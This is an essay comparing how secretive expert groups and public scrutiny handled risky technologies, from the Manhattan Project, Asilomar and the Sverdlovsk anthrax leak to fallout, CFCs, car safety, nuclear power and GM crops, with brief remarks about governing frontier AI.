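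Nearly everyone else accepted the pact against publishing, but it failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. The group's members believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to competitors, and doubted that everyone would obey a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the key result. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

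A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked better because the war had changed physicists' minds. In 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold another, which described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor, but a senior colleague eventually took Szilard's side. In June two Berkeley physicists published a discovery closely related to Turner's paper, and other scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee first. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government.

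It is hard to tell how much this secrecy achieved. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied instead on scarce heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in a leading American journal that same year, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals.

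### The Manhattan Project

The American government's first uranium committee accomplished little in three years. In 1941 British scientists sent it a report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the report away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. The British also pointed out that a design the Americans had been considering would fizzle instead of exploding. This scrutiny from a second group of experts made the bomb possible sooner.

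After General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, the Manhattan Project moved very fast. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, many of whom did not know they were making a bomb. It pursued two very different designs at once and had both ready for use within three days of each other. President Roosevelt kept the main decisions to himself and a few senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science for him, told the physicists not to discuss policy.

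Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Vannevar Bush warned Roosevelt that defending its budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). Bush expected the bomb to cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final figure. In 1944 congressional leaders hid $800 million for it under the heading "expediting production", according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson. Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about the project, the secretary of war told him to trust the government. Truman still worked out part of the secret and told a constituent, so Bush's fear of leaks was reasonable.

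Officials investigated more than 1,500 leaks during the project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). They still missed the most damaging ones. A British civil servant, John Cairncross, sent Moscow a summary of the British report in September 1941, about when American scientists were learning of it. In spring 1943 another source supplied summaries of 237 secret research papers. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb one or two years sooner.

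### A race against a rival who had dropped out

Many of the scientists joined the project to make sure that Hitler did not get the bomb first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) shows how long this fear outlasted any serious German effort. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had seen no intelligence on the subject and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. At about the same time, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave the work a low priority.

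British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German bomb project was making no real progress. Groves replied that he could not safely accept this while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led a scientific mission behind the advancing Allied armies, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who then left Los Alamos. The others kept working, although the bomb was now meant for attacking Japan rather than deterring Germany.

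Newspapers could not have corrected this mistake safely. Ord thinks that Germany would very likely have expanded its project if it had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing. It had the industrial capacity to do so, since it spent more on V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But a few legislators with access to the intelligence could have asked in 1944 whether the original reason for the bomb still held. Groves was badly placed to ask that question, because any remaining doubt about Germany justified continuing his work.

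### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

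The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, found flaws in Teller's assumptions and judged a runaway reaction extremely unlikely. However, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that when the project tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. A year later Teller and two colleagues wrote a secret report comparing the rates of energy gain and loss. They assumed that nitrogen fused more easily than it does, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. Physicists at Oak Ridge, a nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, made the measurements in the 1950s without being told why anyone wanted them.

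The small group correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Bethe later insisted ignition was "simply impossible" and had never been a matter of probabilities. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe told Horgan in an interview that Compton had never seen the calculations and kept worrying.

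Ord objects to how the group checked its answer. Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people who made them wanted their country to have the bomb. He also points to a later error by scientists at the same laboratory. In 1954 they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of five million tons of TNT. It was three times as powerful, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. This is a good reason to want a second opinion when an error could kill everyone, though it doesn't mean that Bethe's reasoning was weak, since the two calculations were very different. Ord suggests that a separate team of physicists could have repeated the work, and another could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. Both teams could have worked in secret.

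### Dissent inside the project

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued in a report to the government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested its first one four years after the report.

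Franck took the report to Washington for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was away, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton had attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save. Historians aren't certain that Stimson saw it. The committee advising him had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

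Five days after the Franck Report, the committee's scientific panel of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*). They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Their report was only about a page long, and none of the four could consult the Japanese specialists or diplomats who might have known what would persuade Japan to surrender.

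Szilard tried again in July with a petition to Truman, who had become president in April, but Truman never received it. As the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts, the petition went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Groves's rule that workers should know only what their jobs required had also limited how many people understood enough to sign. Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Few of the signatories could continue weapons work after the war.

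Outside scrutiny could plausibly have helped with the arms race. The government needed to know how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and the Franck group had a better estimate than Groves did. Diplomats and legislators with access to both estimates could have compared them before Hiroshima. The public is less likely to have stopped the bombing. Franck's group hoped that Americans would object, since polls had found them opposed to using poison gas. But in a Gallup poll in August 1945, after the bombs had fallen, 85% approved of dropping them on Japanese cities. People may answer differently after a victory than they would have before the decision, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the group's hope.

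### The biologists who stopped their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned him to object. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple method for making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and many laboratories could then do similar work.

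Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other gave bacteria genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. The group could not enforce its request, but as far as anyone knows, nobody defied it.

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that became stricter as the apparent risk rose. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, and some would need bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued similar guidelines. The guidelines banned a few kinds of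 experiment outright but applied only to research with NIH money, so private companies could ignore them.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, this group made its concerns public in the letter, and journalists attended Asilomar on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. University scientists did the research and made the first decisions about its safety, which government officials then largely adopted.

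Berg defended the result in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008). By then, researchers had carried out countless experiments without any reported harm to the public. NIH began to relax its rules for these experiments in 1978, after research suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments. By 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

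However, there may have been no accidents simply because the danger was small to begin with. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it as an overreaction. The moratorium is better evidence that scientists can quickly pause research and later resume it than that they can manage a serious danger. They also gave up little, because the moratorium lasted seven months, affected a few kinds of experiment, and threatened no company's survival.

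### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling participants that they would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic alteration of human beings. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists kept control of a broad social question by reducing it to one about laboratory safety, which they were best qualified to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private."

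Nobody arranged a second meeting with a wider membership to discuss the questions beyond laboratory safety, though the organisers of the Asilomar conference could argue that four days were barely enough for safety alone. The biologists also lobbied against federal laws that would have put others in charge. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none.

The public had more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier permitted experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings in summer 1976 and warned that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council suspended the work for three months and asked a board of residents from outside the field to study it. The board included a nurse who was also a nun, an engineer and a man who ran a heating oil business.

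After hearing evidence from both sides for months, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these rules law in February 1977 and applied them to all such research in the city, including work by private companies, which the guidelines had not covered. The residents had understood the subject well enough to reach a moderate decision, and they delayed the research by about half a year. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The city's clear rules may have helped, but the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is enough to explain most of that growth.

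About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited ethicists, security specialists and others from outside the laboratory, and this time added biological weapons to the programme. Participants also discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Two months earlier, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build such organisms, had urged in *Science* that nobody create them. That warning resembled the 1974 letter, but the broader meeting produced separate appeals instead of one set of rules. Biotechnology had become too large, too commercial and too important to armies for colleagues to agree on its rules in a few days.

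Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. By that test, it has been too late for an Asilomar-style conference on AI for some years.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Soviet scientists attended the 1975 meeting. Their government had signed a treaty banning biological weapons three years earlier, but was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that would use the new genetics to make them. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how prominent biologists helped persuade the Communist Party leadership that the programme was worth pursuing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked for it, many knowing only their own part, while a few party and military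 leaders made the decisions.

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. His account is second-hand. Local doctors did not know what they were treating until an autopsy on about 10 April revealed anthrax. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak, so an immediate warning and early antibiotics could probably have saved many of them.

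The Soviet government blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, examined the Soviet explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible. He was independent and highly qualified, but he had only the evidence Soviet officials chose to show him. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue samples. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted military responsibility in 1992, Meselson was able to investigate in the city. His team reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military plant on the day anthrax leaked from it.

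The Soviet programme also relied on the mistaken belief, held by Alibek and his colleagues, that the Americans were secretly cheating on the treaty too. Alibek changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991, about 22 years after the United States had given up its biological weapons.

### Dead sheep and the American decision

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, with little public knowledge. In 1950 the Navy sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco to study how an attack might spread, and residents did not find out until 1976.

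An accident with a chemical weapon brought wider attention. On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, in a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep on nearby land fell ill or died. The Army at first denied responsibility. Eight days after the test, the office of Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document describing it. Congressman Richard McCarthy of New York then publicised an Army plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country by train and dump them in the Atlantic. In July 1969 the press reported that a nerve agent had leaked at an American base on Okinawa.

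That November President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. Jonathan Tucker, in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), treats publicity as one important cause among several. The controversy helped persuade the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to request a full policy review. During the review, officials and scientific advisers argued that biological weapons were unreliable in battle, that nuclear weapons were already a sufficient deterrent, and that further development would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Meselson made similar arguments to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon also wanted to look like a peacemaker during the Vietnam War.

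The details of the decision support Tucker's view. The accidents that angered the public all involved chemical weapons, yet Nixon kept those and gave up the biological ones. Publicity therefore explains the government's 1969 policy review much better than it explains the decision that followed. Without the review, though, the government might not have acted on the experts' arguments, just as it had not acted on similar doubts about the weapons for years.

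### How long the mistakes lasted

| Mistake or accident | Who knew enough to correct or reveal it | Time until they did |
|---|---|---|
| American belief in a close German rival | British and American intelligence, then Groves | About two and a half years |
| Overestimate of the danger from recombinant DNA | Biologists in many countries | About four years |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk | Soviet military, party and KGB officials | 13 years |
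| Nerve agent test at Dugway | The Army, then a senator's office | Eight days |

Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, and two of them were weapons, which governments have unusual reasons to hide. Even so, the small groups were consistently fast. Groves's organisation built a bomb in three years, and the biologists' moratorium took effect as soon as they published it, while Congress never passed a law on the subject.

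The experts' technical work was good, but it depended on a second group of experts to catch errors. The British corrected the American bomb design, the Americans corrected a British mistake about graphite, and Pollack stopped Berg. German physicists made the same graphite mistake, had nobody to correct them, and never discovered it. This supports having several teams with access to one another's work more than it supports involving the whole public, because few members of the public could have checked a measurement of graphite.

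The groups were worst at questioning their own purpose. The Manhattan Project had no procedure for asking what the bomb was for once Germany was no longer a competitor in building one, and the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off its agenda while a participating country was preparing to make them. A legislator or a Cambridge resident could have raised either subject without training in physics or biology.

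How much a group concealed depended largely on what it would lose by telling the truth. The biologists of 1974 risked a short delay and some embarrassment. Soviet leaders would have had to admit breaking a treaty, and they let people die without a warning. A frontier developer that finds a dangerous fault in its best model stands to lose billions of dollars, so we should expect it to be less candid than the biologists were.

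In all of these programmes an insider knew about the problem early. Franck's group had to send its warning through the people it was criticising, and Abramova and Grinberg had to hide their samples until the Soviet Union collapsed. The document about Dugway reached a senator who could publish it and did not answer to the Army.

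## Technologies that came under broad public scrutiny

Parents, consumers, journalists and independent scientists have had much more say over some other technologies. Public pressure helped end most open-air nuclear tests, take ozone-destroying chemicals out of spray cans and put seat belts in American cars. It also helped close German nuclear plants, which were partly replaced by coal, and keep genetically modified crops out of European fields, although scientific reviews have found these crops safe to eat.

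### Fallout in children's teeth

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that was more powerful than its designers had expected, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The wind carried radioactive ash over inhabited islands instead of open sea. It fell on 82 people from Rongelap, 28 American weathermen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land estimated in American Scientist (2006) that fallout would eventually cause 219 thyroid cancers among Marshall Islanders, in addition to the 126 expected without it.

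The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed America's nuclear weapons, denied that atmospheric tests harmed people's health. But Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that the AEC's own studies had raised doubts, especially about strontium-90. This radioactive element behaves like calcium, so when it falls on grass that cows eat, children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*, writes that the AEC was already measuring strontium-90 in the bones of dead people without asking their families.

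In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring strontium-90 in baby teeth, which children lose naturally. A citizens' group in St. Louis took up the idea. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, volunteers, many of them women, held "Tooth Roundups" in schools and gave each donor a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". They collected more than 300,000 teeth, and the US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory to test them. In 1963 the survey reported that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951. Mangano, whose own organisation studies the teeth, gives a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. Surveys in several European countries also found that levels rose sharply during the nuclear tests and fell sharply after the 1963 test ban treaty.

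UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) puts the average person's yearly dose from fallout at 0.11 millisieverts at its peak in 1963 and about 0.005 today. Even the peak was only about 4% of the dose from natural sources, so nobody could have identified the victims from cancer statistics. Simon and his colleagues estimate that external radiation from fallout might eventually cause 22,000 cancers among Americans, half of them fatal, compared with about 60 million cancers from other causes. The teeth gave the public a clear measure of exposure long before anyone could count the deaths.

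The baby tooth survey probably had less influence on the treaty than its admirers suggest. President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing in the same month that Kalckar's article appeared, and the St. Louis laboratory opened only in 1961. Wider fear of fallout had influenced him earlier. In 1954 he complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Yet the public did not always favour restraint. In July 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Americans approved of testing by two to one. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium that September, and the United States soon resumed testing.

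Historians and participants disagree about why the two countries then agreed. The History News Network quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC in the 1960s, as crediting "persistent pressure" from political leaders and popular movements. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubted that public opinion alone would have been enough, and gave more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Burr and Montford also stress Kennedy's wish to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, particularly to China. Wittner's *Looking Back* gives a critical role to a private citizen, the anti-nuclear campaigner Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Public fear probably kept a ban on the agenda for years, but the missile crisis and the two leaders' interests better explain why they signed it in 1963.

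The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Negotiators had spent years arguing over how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not accept enough inspections to satisfy the Americans. The arms race continued, and the nuclear powers carried out about 50 underground tests a year until the 1990s. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty was a success for public health but helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* points out that public pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry.

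### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs would drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), passes it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and can then start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

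Before anyone had observed any ozone loss from CFCs, environmental groups publicised the hypothesis that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer (Harrison, 2023, *Efficacy of AI Activism*), and many Americans stopped buying aerosols. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, and Oregon passed a ban the same year. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Switching cost consumers very little because cheap hydrocarbon gases or a hand pump could do the same job.

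Public interest then faded, although refrigerators, foam and solvents still used CFCs in growing amounts. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning drastically each spring. In September 1987, before scientists had established the cause of this "ozone hole", governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they tightened it to require a complete phase-out.

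The Montreal Protocol has been very successful. According to the World Meteorological Organization, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls by 2022. The organization expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that had kept increasing its use of CFCs and found that it would lose two thirds of its ozone layer by 2065.

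Experts deserve much of the credit. Two chemists discovered the problem, and government scientists persuaded the United States to push for a strict treaty. Harrison also points out that protecting the ozone layer was in America's interest whatever other countries did. By one estimate, carrying out the protocol alone would have gained the United States $3.5 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, came to support regulation partly because it expected to profit from substitutes.

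Those who credit the public can point out that consumers turned away from aerosols eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. American firms that had already lost the aerosol market also had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. In Britain, a Friends of the Earth boycott may have persuaded the aerosol industry to stop opposing regulation, which helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol in 1990. Harrison is less sure that the boycott changed the industry's position, because its profits were changing at the same time.

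Independent measurement remained useful after the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about two years. Scientists had detected the violation by sampling air thousands of miles away, so they didn't need permission to enter a factory.

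### Ralph Nader and safer cars

For decades, American car makers and safety campaigns blamed road deaths mainly on bad drivers. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that manufacturers should also design cars to avoid accidents and to protect people in a crash. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and in March 1966 the company's president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. The publicity helped Nader, and in September President Johnson signed a law that allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. The first standards included rules on seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that would collapse instead of spearing the driver.

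In 1966, about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, compared with about 1.1 in 2019. This 80% drop is hard to attribute to regulation alone, because the rate had also fallen by almost 80% between 1921 and 1960, from about 24 to 5, before the federal government regulated car design. Better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers all contributed. But the rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s, so it is harder to assume that it would have kept falling without regulation.

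The economist Sam Peltzman challenged the law in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He estimated how income, alcohol, speed and other factors had influenced road deaths before regulation, then projected what the death rate would have been afterwards without it. The actual rate was about the same as his projection, even though engineering studies implied that the new safety devices should have prevented many deaths. Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly. He found signs that the devices had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

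Later evidence mostly went against him. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that people drove more dangerously, but the benefit was considerably smaller than the government had estimated. That gap is a reason for caution about the best-known official figure. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960. Even a fraction of that number would make car safety one of the most valuable results of public scrutiny.

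Nader was less convincing about the car that made him famous, the Chevrolet Corvair. He claimed in his first chapter that it was prone to go out of control, but a 1972 government study found that the early Corvair was no more likely to do so than comparable cars of its time. The mistake did limited damage because the law did not depend on it. Padded dashboards and seat belts help people in any car, and regulators could test each device separately.

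### Nuclear power

The case against public scrutiny is stronger for nuclear power. Opponents in the United States had real influence from the start of the 1970s. In 1971 citizens' groups won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The ruling forced the Atomic Energy Commission to examine the environmental effects of new reactors much more thoroughly and held up licences for about 18 months. Building a reactor took about six years in the late 1960s and often more than ten by the 1980s, when high interest rates made each year of delay very expensive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never sold power commercially, because local and state officials, under public pressure, refused to support an evacuation plan.

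Opposition and regulation explain only part of the rising cost of nuclear plants. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, found that "soft" factors such as supervising workers caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Some of these could be effects of changing rules. Poor productivity mattered too, and safety regulation accounted for only part of the growing cost of containment buildings. Demand for electricity was also slowing. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

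Abandoning nuclear power can increase deaths, depending on what replaces it. In *Electricity Generation and Health* (2007), Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that accidents and air pollution in Europe cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so by these figures, replacing it entirely with coal would cause about 200 extra deaths annually. Modern coal plants with good filters would cause fewer, and wind farms would cause hardly any.

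Germany offers the best-studied example of public scrutiny of nuclear power. Protests against nuclear plants began in the 1970s and helped create the Green party. In 1998 the Greens joined a government that agreed to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the plants' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans demonstrated, and within months Merkel's government had permanently closed eight reactors and planned to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

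In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the reactor closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version, circulated in 2020, had estimated a cost of about $12 billion and 1,100 extra deaths a year. The Washington Examiner reported the death estimate in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Since the published cost is lower and consists mostly of deaths, 1,100 may be too high.

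Defenders of the phase-out can point out that the study can value deaths from pollution much more precisely than a disaster that has not happened. Even so, closing the German reactors would save money only if it prevented an accident as costly as Fukushima every 22 to 58 years. Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen in 2016, or about €175 billion. The world's reactors had suffered two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 725 years. Even if an accident in crowded Germany cost five times as much, the phase-out would have to prevent one every 110 to 290 years to save money.

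A better defence is that the anti-nuclear movement also promoted wind and solar power. The government that agreed the first phase-out introduced generous subsidies for renewable energy in 2000, and German demand helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. In the long run, this could outweigh the harm from the closures. But Germany could have subsidised solar panels and closed coal plants while keeping its reactors.

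The public was slow to notice the harm. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes reports that 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. He suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. In April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, 59% of Germans told pollsters for the broadcaster ARD that closing the last plants was wrong. The harm was also hard to see in Japan. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that closing reactors after Fukushima raised electricity prices, so people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

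Secrecy had a worse record on accidents. Soviet officials knew before 1986 that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. They did not properly warn the operators, and this flaw contributed to the explosion. The reactor also lacked the kind of containment building that kept most of the radioactivity inside at Three Mile Island. The Western public was right to demand protection from such accidents, but it went well beyond that when it pushed to close plants even where that meant burning more coal.

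### GM crops

The public reaction to GM crops in Europe was faster and more complete. The first shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996, a few months after British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people who ate beef. Officials had assured the public for years that beef was safe. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Campaigners and newspapers linked the new crops to both events, though neither involved GM food. Opposition to GM food in Britain rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products.

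In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals of GM crops, and the European Union authorised none from late 1998 until 2004. Harrison notes that Europe still grows only one, which accounts for about 0.05% of the world's GM crops. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe, but opponents nicknamed the company "Monsatan".

A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined nearly 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. It also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little, and found no difference that suggested harm. Insect-resistant crops had allowed farmers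 to spray less insecticide, but heavy use of herbicide-tolerant crops had led to herbicide-resistant weeds. National statistics did not show that GM crops had made American yields rise faster.

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014) and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in developing countries. Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes discouraged African governments from approving such crops, partly because those governments feared losing export markets. In 2002 Zambia rejected GM maize that donors had sent as food aid during a severe shortage.

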